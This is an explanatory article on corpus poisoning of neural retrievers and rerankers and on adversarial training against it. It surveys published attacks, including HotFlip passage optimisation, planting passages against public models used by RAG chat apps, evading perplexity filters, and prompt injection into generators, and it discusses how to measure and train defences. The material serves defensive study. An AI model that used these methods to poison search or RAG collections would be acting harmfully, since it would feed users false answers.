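# Adversarial training of dense retrievers and neural rankers against poisoned passages

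## How a poisoned passage reaches the top, and what adversarial training changes

Search engines, and chatbots that look up documents before they answer, increasingly rank text with neural networks. The network scores each passage in a collection against the user's query, and the system shows the highest-scoring passages to the user or adds them to a language model's prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Much of the text in these collections comes from strangers, who can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or publish a web page. Any of them can write a poisoned passage, which is text designed to make the network score it far too highly. Adding such a passage to the collection without changing the network is called corpus poisoning.

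To defend a network with adversarial training, the developer builds poisoned passages during training and adjusts the network's weights until those passages no longer score well. Because of how the network produces its scores, it is hard to make this protection hold against passages the developer did not think of.

### How a neural ranker scores a passage

A dense retriever processes the query and the passage separately. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to convert the query into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. A second copy does the same for the passage. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. Since the passage's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute vectors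 for the whole collection in advance, 21 million passages in this case, and at query time only has to find the ones that score highest against the query's vector. Unlike keyword search, a dense retriever does not need the words to match, so it can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that only has the word "villain".

A reranker reads the query and the passage together. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) joined the two texts into one sequence of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), ran BERT over it, and used a single extra layer to turn the output into a probability that the passage is relevant. *RocketQA* (2020), a paper on training retrievers, describes joint reading as the more capable design but inefficient. The network has to run again for every query-passage pair, so nothing can be computed in advance. Nogueira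 and Cho therefore applied it only to the 1,000 passages that BM25, an older keyword-matching formula, had already picked out. In a system with both stages, a poisoned passage has to get past the retriever before the reranker scores it.

Both kinds of neural ranker learn to score from examples. The usual loss, the quantity that training makes small, is contrastive:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,p_j^-)/\tau}}$$

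Here $q$ is the query, $p^+$ is a passage relevant to it, $p_1^-$ to $p_n^-$ are negatives, or wrong answers, and $s$ is the network's score. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a given gap in score matters. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. Karpukhin and colleagues used no temperature, which is equivalent to $\tau = 1$. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a dense retriever and a reranker with this loss, using seven negatives per query and, for the retriever, a temperature of 0.01.

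Their retriever scores by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. If all eight passages tie, the loss is log 8, about 2.08. If the relevant passage leads every negative by 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.05, and with a lead of 0.1 it is almost zero. Each negative affects the weight update in proportion to its share of the sum, so late in training only the negatives that score close to the relevant passage (hard negatives) still have much effect. The choice of negatives therefore matters. Karpukhin and colleagues got their best model by using as negatives the passages that answered the other questions in the same batch, plus one passage that BM25 ranked highly although it did not contain the answer.

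### Why nonsense can score highly

Those negatives are all ordinary passages from the collection, and the loss includes no other kind of text. But the network can score any string of tokens. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{224}$ possible passages of 50 tokens, while Nogueira and Cho trained their reranker on 12.8 million query–passage pairs. The score is therefore an extrapolation for nearly all possible passages, and some of those scores are probably high.

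In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) used a model's gradients to build texts that are unrelated to a given input but that the model judges equivalent to it. With at least 99% confidence, a paraphrase-detection model matched a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer to a string beginning "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad". In document retrieval, inserting such strings moved the median rank of irrelevant documents from 1,000 to about 10. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that a cruder method, repeating the query or its keywords inside an irrelevant passage, also raises attack success against both retrievers and rerankers.

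Retrievers that score passages by dot product have a further weakness. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them, so a passage with a very long vector gets a high score for every query that lies even loosely in its direction. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found such long vectors when they attacked Contriever, one such retriever. Capping the length of passage vectors cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, so length clearly accounted for most of the attack's success. The cap also lowered ordinary retrieval accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4%.

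Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but an attacker can still exploit direction. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) observed that some models crowd their vectors into a narrow region, so even random pairs of texts score as similar. Those models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because one well-placed passage lies close to many queries. This correlation comes from a handful of models, and the paper leaves open whether the crowding causes the vulnerability.

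### HotFlip, and the first corpus poisoning attack

An attacker cannot find poisoned passages by trying every combination of tokens, since testing the whole vocabulary at just one position would take about 30,000 runs of the network. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for attacking text classifiers that replaces most of those runs with an estimate. The gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding (the vector that represents the token in the network) gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. Multiplying this gradient by the embedding of every other token roughly predicts how each swap would change the score. This takes one backward pass through the network and one matrix multiplication.

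Zhong and colleagues adapted the method to dense retrievers, with passages of 50 tokens:

1. Start from a random passage in the collection and pick one of its tokens at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the passage's average similarity to a batch of 64 sample queries, and use it to forecast the effect of every possible replacement.
3. Run the network on the 100 most promising replacements and keep the one that raises the similarity most.
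4. Repeat, for 5,000 steps in all.

As Ben-Tov and Sharif point out, a passage's average similarity to many queries equals its similarity to the queries' average vector, so the attacker only has to aim at a single point. To cover more varied queries, Zhong and colleagues sorted the sample queries into clusters and built one passage per cluster. The resulting passages are gibberish, but some of the words are recognizably related to the queries. For example, the passage for a cluster of basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "russell" among words like "cinematography" and "parades".

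Earlier attacks, including the one by Song and colleagues, altered a passage to raise its rank for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues were the first to state the broader problem, in which an attacker adds a few new passages meant to be retrieved for queries nobody has asked yet. They counted an attack on a query as successful if at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top 20 results, though other studies use different cutoffs. The table gives their success rates in percent on unseen queries from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that they ran against 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

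| Retriever | 1 poisoned passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (trained without labeled pairs) | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on labeled web queries | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

DPR, from Karpukhin and colleagues, and ANCE are both retrievers trained on labeled pairs. With 500 poisoned passages, still under 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the test queries for every retriever. The passages also worked on subjects they were not built for. Fifty passages optimized against Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial dataset. The attack also worked when the passages carried a chosen message. Zhong and colleagues fixed the opening words to a conspiracy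 claim about chemtrails and optimized only the rest, and ten of these passages succeeded on 59.6% of queries.

The most alarming of these figures are for Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif consider too vulnerable to represent retrievers in general. Newer models look much better under the same kind of attack. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) inserted 50 HotFlip passages and measured success rates on Natural Questions of 94.8% against Contriever, 5.2% against Qwen3 and zero against GTE. The last two are built on large language models. The advantage is uneven, since on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the rate was 43.8% for Linq, another retriever of this generation. Low rates may also reflect the limits of HotFlip as much as the robustness of the retriever. Using an improved optimizer and queries that all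 concerned one topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif found a small Qwen3 retriever about as easy to attack as the average older model.

### What the attacker has to know

HotFlip needs gradients, so only a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, can run it directly on the target. A black-box attacker can at most submit text and observe what comes back. HotFlip passages built against a public model mostly fail against a secret one. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% between closely related retrievers and no successes between different families, and Li and colleagues measured rates below 1% for every pairing of eight retrievers.

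That offers little protection to the many operators who use public models. MiniLM, a popular open retriever, had over 300 million downloads by early 2025. Ben-Tov and Sharif had optimized ten passages disparaging Harry Potter against MiniLM. They hid these passages, unchanged, in the text of the Potter novels and loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM by default. A poisoned passage reached the language model's prompt for 65% of their 20 questions about the character, and 35% of the answers turned negative.

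Keeping a model's weights secret is not a full defense either, because many attacks need only its scores. Tamber and colleagues, for instance, used character edits and word swaps proposed by a separate language model. An attacker can also train an imitation of the target and attack the imitation, an approach that *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes among earlier attacks on rankers. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for optimizing text against models, includes a recipe for poisoning proprietary embedding models using only their public interface.

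None of these attackers alters the model. In training-data poisoning, the attacker slips examples into the data the model learns from, and the damage ends up in the weights. Deleting a poisoned passage from a searched collection ends the attack, but deleting it from the training data after training does not repair the model. "Corpus poisoning" can refer to either attack. Schuster and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2020 paper that Zhong and colleagues class as training-data poisoning, and *Led to Mislead* applies it to both. In adversarial training, the developer deliberately adds poisoned passages to the training data and marks them as wrong answers.

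### Adversarial training as a problem with two levels

The standard formulation comes from image classification, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out. For a training set of $N$ images it comes to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i)$$

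Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to that image, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The inner part of the formula is the largest loss that an allowed change can cause on each image. Training chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over all $N$ images as small as possible. In practice, the developer attacks each batch and updates the weights on the attacked examples before moving to the next.

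For a ranker, $x_i$ becomes a query with its relevant passage and its negatives, and $L$ can be the contrastive loss above. The set $\mathcal{S}$ becomes a rule for which changes to the text are allowed, such as replacing up to five words with synonyms, inserting one sentence, or writing any 50 tokens. The plus sign then stands for making one of these changes, since a small number can't be added to a word.

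If the worst-case loss comes out near zero, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds on the data. This guarantee covers only $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the inner search finds the true maximum. For images, there is decent evidence that the search comes close. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to increase the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

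Text can't be changed in such small steps. HotFlip uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing a token, but a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to an embedding, and replacing a token changes it a lot. HotFlip's predictions can therefore be badly wrong, and checking every possible passage is impossible. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their optimizer with the HotFlip attack of Zhong and colleagues on the same models. Against the retriever E5, with one poisoned passage per known query, HotFlip reached the top ten for 35% of queries and the new optimizer for all of them. Part of the gap arises because some of the token sequences HotFlip finds turn into different tokens when they are written out as text and tokenized again. A developer who had trained against HotFlip alone would have been minimizing a loss well below the true worst case.

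Training makes the approximation even coarser, because the search has to run again for every batch. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 with a classifier of news articles. To save time, they computed one gradient per training text and made all the character changes at once, while their test attack searched step by step. Adversarial training lowered the test attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error rate on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%. They attributed the remaining 69% mainly to the mismatch between the training and test attacks. They also tried adding worst-case noise to the embeddings instead of changing characters. This again allows the small steps that PGD relies on, but the resulting vectors correspond to no actual text, and the test attack still succeeded 87.43% of the time.

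## Choosing the threat and measuring the untrained model

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same attack on their classifier before and after adversarial training. It succeeded 98% of the time before training, so they could tell that training had helped, though only partly. A developer who wants to harden a ranker needs the same kind of baseline, and measuring it requires deciding what the attacker can do and what counts as a success. Both decisions greatly affect the result. Tamber and colleagues measured success rates from 4% to 100% on a single untrained retriever, depending on the attack and the success condition.

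### What the attacker knows and wants

The assumptions about the attacker determine the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes in the training formula. The easiest assumption to settle is the attacker's access to the model. The developer already has the weights needed for a white-box test, and Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that weaker tests understate how vulnerable a model is. White-box access is also a realistic assumption for many operators, since seven of the ten best retrievers at the time of their study were open source. A black-box test estimates how well one outsider would do, and the estimate is only as accurate as that outsider's imitation of the model.

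Knowledge of the queries makes a very large difference. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran one optimizer against nine retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries, under three assumptions:

- The attacker knows the exact query. One poisoned passage ranked first for every query they tried, on all nine retrievers.
- The attacker knows the topic and has a sample of queries about it. With ten poisoned passages, at least one reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers.
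- The attacker wants to catch any query at all. With 100 poisoned passages, the rate was between 5% and 20% on most retrievers.

The same retriever can therefore look very vulnerable or fairly robust. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider attacks on a topic the most realistic, since someone spreading a rumor about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that figure but can't predict how they will word their queries. An attacker who knows the wording may not need an optimizer. Filling the end of a passage with the query got it into the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever, though this mostly failed when the attacker knew only the topic.

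An attacker can also work without any queries. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025) cluster the collection and take the passage nearest each cluster's center. For each of these passages, they build a text with nearly the same vector but few of the same words. They argue that this text does not need to make sense, because the attack succeeds when a user reads a top result and finds it useless.

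That is a reasonable standard for vandalism, but an attacker who wants to spread a claim has to include readable words, and this lowered the success rate in Zhong and colleagues' tests. If the operator filters out gibberish, the whole passage has to read well. A common filter uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such a filter caught their standard passages, but the attack kept most of its success when they made the optimizer favor fluent text or cut the optimized part from 100 tokens to ten.

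Human readers may not be much better at spotting poisoned passages. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack that produces fluent passages. Raters marked 14.7% of these as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine documents. The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but the test was too small to show that the two kinds of text are indistinguishable. The raters also gave the poisoned passages lower coherence scores (3.84 out of 5, compared with 4.41).

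### When an attack counts as successful

Papers use "attack success rate" for several quantities. A common one is the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top $k$ results. Zhong and colleagues set $k$ to 20, and Ben-Tov and Sharif usually set it to 10. Tamber and colleagues count an attack that edits an irrelevant passage as successful only if the passage ranks first. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, they count any increase in the passage's score, reasoning that irrelevant text should never help. Researchers studying word substitution attacks often count any rise in rank.

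Li, Lupart and colleagues count a ranking as attacked if the poisoned passage scores higher than the lowest-scoring relevant passage. A user who wanted to read every relevant passage would then come across the poisoned one along the way. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, include the language model that writes the answer (the generator). For a query $q$ with correct answer $a$, a genuine passage $p$ and a poisoned one $\tilde{p}$, they require both

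$$s(q,\tilde{p}) > s(q,p) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a \mid q,\tilde{p}) < P(a \mid q,p)$$

so the poisoned passage must score higher than the genuine one and must also make the correct answer less probable.

To see how far these conditions diverge, suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and three passages in the collection are relevant. The attacker copies an irrelevant passage about rice cookers that ranks ninth, edits it to claim that rice keeps for three weeks, and adds the copy to the collection. The copy ranks fourth, and the top ten now looks like this:

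| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | relevant, has the answer | irrelevant | relevant | **poisoned copy** | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant | irrelevant | unedited original |

| Success condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned passage in the top 10 or top 20 | Success | The copy ranks fourth |
| An edited irrelevant passage at rank 1 | Failure | Three passages score higher |
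| Any rise in rank or score | Success | The text ranked ninth before the edit |
| Above the lowest-ranked relevant passage | Success | That passage ranks eighth |
| Above the right passage, with the generator misled | Failure | The passage with the answer ranks first |

Over a hundred lists like this one, the success rate would be 100% under three of the conditions and 0% under the other two. The verdict under the last condition would be "failure" even if a chatbot read the top five passages and told the user that rice keeps for three weeks. The verdicts also depend on the relevance labels. If the assessors had marked only the first passage as relevant, the copy would no longer outrank any relevant passage.

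The choice of success condition also changes results on real data. Li, Lupart and colleagues scored the same attacks in more than one way, and included a control that adds random noise to a passage's token embeddings and turns the result back into text. On TREC DL 19, a test set with about 95 relevant passages per query, the noise outranked the lowest-scoring relevant passage in 73.5% of rankings but reached the top ten in only 2.3%. With that many relevant passages, the lowest one ranks so low that almost any passage can outrank it. On a set of Quora questions with 1.6 relevant passages per query, HotFlip outranked the lowest-scoring relevant passage in only 14.0% of rankings but put a passage in the top ten in 52.7%. The condition can even change which attack looks stronger. On TREC DL 19, their own method outranked the lowest-scoring relevant passage more often than HotFlip did (98.4%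 against 89.9%) but reached the top ten less often (43.4% against 68.2%).

The condition that involves the generator requires only that the correct answer become less probable, so a tester who cares about wrong answers should count them directly. With a clean collection, the system that Li, Zhang and Zhang attacked gave the exact reference answer to 82% of 100 questions from Natural Questions. In one configuration, their attack met both requirements for 99.2% of passages, but the system still answered 71% of the questions correctly. An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, met both for 89.8% of passages and left accuracy at 83%.

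Rates also differ in their denominators. The top-$k$ rates are shares of queries. For attacks that edit words, Tamber and colleagues report a share of edited passages, with three passages for each of the 97 queries in their test sets. Their rates for inserted text are shares of all the altered texts they generated. Their untrained retriever failed against every HotFlip edit, 31.2% of inserted sentences, and 4.31% of inserted queries. The HotFlip search had up to 512 steps to find a winning edit, while each inserted query was a single attempt that had to reach first place, so the low rate for inserted queries doesn't show that the attack is weak in general.

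When testing a reranker, the tester also has to decide whether the poisoned passage must first be retrieved. Tamber and colleagues edited passages and ranked them among the retriever's 100 candidates without requiring the edited versions to be retrieved. Word and character edits succeeded 94% to 98% of the time against the untrained reranker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) measured how retrieval affects prompt-injection attacks, which plant instructions for the generator in a document. When attacked documents that had started at rank 10 went through retrieval again, only 79.9% on average stayed in the top ten. The most effective attack against the reranker alone lifted documents from rank 10 to an average rank of 3.84, but its added text diluted their content and made them less likely to be retrieved. Testing the reranker alone is still useful for training it, but overstates the risk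 to the whole system.

### Whether newer and larger retrievers are safer

Adversarial training would be less urgent if ordinary progress in retrievers had already made them resistant to poisoned passages. The best evidence on this comes from the April 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who attacked eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They largely followed the procedure of Zhong and colleagues, with full access to each model, 10 or 50 HotFlip passages and the same top-20 condition on held-out queries. They repeated each attack with five random seeds.

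The table shows average success rates in percent, for 10 passages before the slash and 50 after it. The last column is nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality (higher is better), on the clean HotpotQA collection.

| Retriever | Parameters, release | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (fine-tuned) | 110M, Jan 2022 | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 | 63.8 |
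| BGE-M3 | 561M, Jan 2024 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 | 69.5 |
| Linq | 7B, May 2024 | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 | 76.4 |
| GTE | 7B, Jun 2024 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 73.0 |
| ReasonIR | 8B, Apr 2025 | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8B, Jul 2025 | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 | 76.8 |
| DIVER | 4B, Aug 2025 | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 | 65.8 |
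| ReasonEmbed | 8B, Oct 2025 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 | 44.4 |

All six newer models did far better than Contriever, but much of that gap probably has little to do with age. Contriever scores by dot product and the other seven models by cosine similarity, so the gap probably comes largely from the weakness with long vectors. BGE-M3 is a fairer comparison because it is the only other model in the table that is not built on a large language model, and its results are much closer to those of the newer models. On MS MARCO with 50 passages, it did better than DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which are about seven and fourteen times its size.

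Size and release date don't predict robustness well among the newer models either. GTE and Linq both have 7 billion parameters and came out a month apart, yet an attack with 50 passages never succeeded against GTE and succeeded on 43.8% of HotpotQA queries against Linq. ReasonEmbed, the most recent model, builds on Qwen3 and has as many parameters as the Qwen3 retriever in the table, but the same attack succeeded at least twice as often against it on every dataset. Within the Qwen3 family, size seemed to help. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 11.0% for the 8-billion one, although the 4-billion version did slightly better than the largest on Natural Questions.

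GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so outsiders cannot say why it is so resistant. Li and colleagues did find a clue. Across seven retrievers on MS MARCO, models whose vectors were more similar to one another were also easier to poison, with a correlation of 0.91. They then trained a small Qwen3 retriever to spread its vectors out, but it performed no better on reworded queries. They do not report poisoning the retrained model, so it is still unclear whether crowded vectors cause the vulnerability to poisoned passages.

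A zero against HotFlip also doesn't show that a retriever would resist a stronger attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their stronger optimizer on three newer retrievers: the smallest Qwen3 model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella, and GTE-ModernBERT, which is a different model from the GTE in the table. When the attacker knew the exact query, the attacker's passage reached the top ten every time on all three. They did not test retrievers of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the larger models would resist this optimizer.

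Li and colleagues measured near-zero transfer rates, even with Contriever as the target, but this may not mean that operators are safe if they keep their model secret. The study did not train imitations of the target, partly because of the cost and partly because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is. Its passages were also gibberish tuned to one model. Li, Zhang and Zhang had a language model rewrite a genuine passage to contain a false answer, and used a public embedding model in place of the retriever they were attacking. On Natural Questions, 66% to 79% of their passages still scored higher than the genuine ones. Fluent, on-topic text apparently transfers between models far better than gibberish does, at least when the attacker knows the query.

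Operators have good reason to choose a retriever partly by its measured resistance to poisoned passages, since knowing its size and release date is no substitute for that measurement.

### The baseline record

A success rate is only useful later if the developer also writes down how it came about. For one entry in the table above, the record would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, cosine similarity |
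| Attack | HotFlip with access to the weights, optimized on HotpotQA training queries |
| Budget | 50 passages of 50 tokens, in a collection of 5.2 million; also the number of search steps and of candidates per step |
| Success condition | At least one poisoned passage in the top 20, as a share of 7,405 held-out queries |
| Success rate | 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points over five seeds |
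| Clean nDCG@10 | 76.8 |

The record of a test should include the attack's implementation and search budget as well as its name. Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran HotFlip against the fine-tuned Contriever on MS MARCO, using 50 passages of 50 tokens, and measured how often poisoned passages appeared in the top 20. Zhong and colleagues reported 34.9%, while Li and colleagues reported 89.3%, probably in large part because they used an optimized version of HotFlip. Tamber and colleagues warn that a small search budget makes a model look more robust than it is.

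The clean nDCG@10 is there to catch a ranker that resists attack at the expense of ordinary searches, as Contriever did when Zhong and colleagues capped the length of its vectors. To compute it, one adds up a credit for each relevant passage in the top ten, which shrinks with its rank $i$:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if it is not (some test sets use finer grades). Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. In the rice example, the relevant passages ranked first, third and seventh before the attack, for an nDCG@10 of 0.860. The poisoned copy pushed the last of them down to eighth, which lowered nDCG@10 to 0.852. A drop that small would be easy to miss, so the developer has to track the success rate as well as ranking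 quality.

After training, the developer should run the attack again from scratch on the new weights, with the same settings. Retesting with the old poisoned passages would prove very little, because almost any further training might defeat them, whether or not it made the model harder to attack. In the transfer tests by Zhong and colleagues, passages built against Contriever almost always failed against its fine-tuned version, although that fine-tuning had nothing to do with security.

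## Generating adversarial passages and training on them as negatives

Once a developer has measured a baseline, the simplest defense is to add an attack's poisoned passages to the training data as negatives, or wrong answers. The network and the contrastive loss stay the same, and only the list of negatives changes. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, lists training on hard negatives as one way to make the retriever more robust. Results so far are mixed, partly because some passages labeled as negatives are correct answers.

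### One training step

Suppose the temperature is 0.01, the relevant passage has a cosine of 0.80 with the query, and a poisoned passage has 0.82. Ordinary negatives at 0.70 or below add almost nothing to the sum, so the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{0.80/0.01}}{e^{0.80/0.01}+e^{0.82/0.01}} = \log(1+e^{2}) \approx 2.13$$

The poisoned passage makes up 88% of the sum, so nearly all of the weight update goes into raising the relevant passage's score and lowering the poisoned one's. If the poisoned passage's score drops to 0.78 and the relevant one's stays at 0.80, the loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.13. If the poisoned passage's score dropped to 0.75, the loss would be below 0.01 and the passage would have almost no further effect on training.

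The developer wants to stop other poisoned passages as well as this one. Training on this passage as a negative should also lower the scores of similar passages, because the network uses the same weights for every text. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, and the network could just memorize the training passages.

Passages made in advance can also become outdated, because the search runs only once, against the original weights, instead of again for every batch. After some training, the stored passages may all be easy negatives, while an attacker who searches again could still find new ones that work. The developer can regenerate the passages from time to time, but only if each one takes little enough compute to make.

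### Where the passages come from

HotFlip is an obvious source of adversarial passages, but the original search is slow. On an Nvidia L40 GPU, Zhong and colleagues' code takes about four hours to make one 50-token passage, so 7,000 training passages would take one GPU more than three years. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut the time per passage to 15 minutes in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. Their code computes the queries' average vector (the centroid) once, stores it, and compares the passage only with that, whereas the original compares the passage with each query in a batch separately.

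The faster attack is about as strong as the original. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, it succeeded on 95.4% of queries against the fine-tuned Contriever, versus 96.0% for the original code, and on 43.4% against ANCE, versus 34.5%. It is less reliable with a single passage. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, the standard deviation over five random seeds rose from 1.3 to 21.2 points, but a developer who needs thousands of passages can tolerate some weak ones.

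Zhong and colleagues reported only 34.9% for the fine-tuned Contriever on MS MARCO, but Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas got 95.3% when they ran the original code, so the speed-up doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues also measured a success rate of 48.4% where Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5%, which they suspect is a typo.

HotFlip generates gibberish passages (for example, "brought georgian electronic ticking flight predators officials summit") that sometimes include the special markers BERT uses to separate texts. A retriever trained on these passages could learn to penalize the markers and little else.

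Li, Lupart and colleagues avoid swapping tokens one by one. They first train a reconstruction model, which takes the vectors that a retriever computes for a text's tokens and turns them back into text, recovering about 99% of the tokens. To attack a document, they alter its token vectors with a small network and then decode the result. They train this small network afresh for each document, with the loss

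$$L_{\text{attack}} = \text{MSE} - \min(\text{CE},\, 5)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the altered and original vectors. Keeping it small keeps the new text close to the original in the ranking. CE, the cross-entropy, rises as the original words become less probable in the decoded text, so subtracting it pushes the generator toward different words. Without the cap of 5, the CE term could grow without limit and outweigh the MSE term.

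This takes about two minutes per document, on average a quarter of the time the accelerated HotFlip needed on the same hardware. The output is still nonsense, but it is much closer to ordinary language than HotFlip's. On TREC DL 19 its perplexity was 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip, and on the Quora questions a perplexity filter could hardly separate it from genuine documents.

An even faster option is Vec2Text, a method for recovering a text from its vector. *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) uses it to generate passages that match the average vector of a cluster of queries, such as "when does the 7 episode season of the new two come out". Each passage takes five seconds to generate, but training Vec2Text for one retriever took about five days. The individual passages are also weak. Ten of them reached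 the top 100 for 3.6% of queries, compared with 10.5% for ten HotFlip passages. A thousand Vec2Text passages reached it for 52.1%, but generating that many with the original HotFlip would have taken too much computation to try.

Developers can use a language model to write fluent negatives. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) describes giving GPT-5 a query, a relevant passage and an existing negative, and asking for a new passage that keeps the topic and wording but is irrelevant or contradictory. This is cheap, but *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that adding such passages naively often fails to improve a retriever and can make it worse. Some passages were too generic or drifted off topic, and even the suitable ones differed statistically from real passages in the collection. A retriever could therefore learn to recognize the language model's style and treat it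 as the sign of a wrong answer. To prevent this, the paper proposes adding a training term that makes the similarity scores of generated and real negatives follow the same distribution, so that the scores no longer indicate which passages were generated.

| Source | Time per passage | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, original code | 4 hours (L40 GPU) or 2 hours (H100) | Gibberish |
| HotFlip with query centroids | 15 minutes (L40) | Gibberish |
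| Embedding-space generator | About 2 minutes (L4), after training a reconstruction model | Nonsense with more natural phrasing |
| Vec2Text | 5 seconds (H100), after about 5 days of training | Short, garbled questions |
| Language-model rewrite | One model response | Fluent and on topic |
| Inserted sentence or query | Almost none | A real or scrambled passage with an addition |

Generating 7,000 passages one after another would take about 73 days with the faster HotFlip, ten days with the embedding-space generator, and ten hours with Vec2Text once it has been trained. These times are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differ.

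### Training on nonsense and on injected text

Li, Lupart and colleagues tried the method on a small scale. They took 7,000 pairs of queries and relevant documents from MS MARCO, about 1.3% of its training pairs, and generated one adversarial document from each relevant one. They then fine-tuned SimLM, a BERT-sized dense retriever, using these as negatives alongside the other documents in each batch. The attack's success rate fell on all six test sets, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms. Average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

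Most attacks still work after a relative fall of 7.9%. Before training, the success rate averaged about 69% over the six sets, so a uniform reduction would bring it to about 64%. Success meant outranking the lowest-scoring relevant document, which even random noise did in most TREC DL 19 rankings, so the success rate is weak evidence about the top ten results.

It is also unclear how much of the fall came from the adversarial documents, because there was no comparison with a SimLM fine-tuned on the same 7,000 pairs without them. It is not stated whether the attack was rerun against the new weights, and reusing old passages would exaggerate the protection. The test used only the attack that had generated the training documents. Li, Lupart and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it mainly shows that a developer can generate enough documents to try this kind of training.

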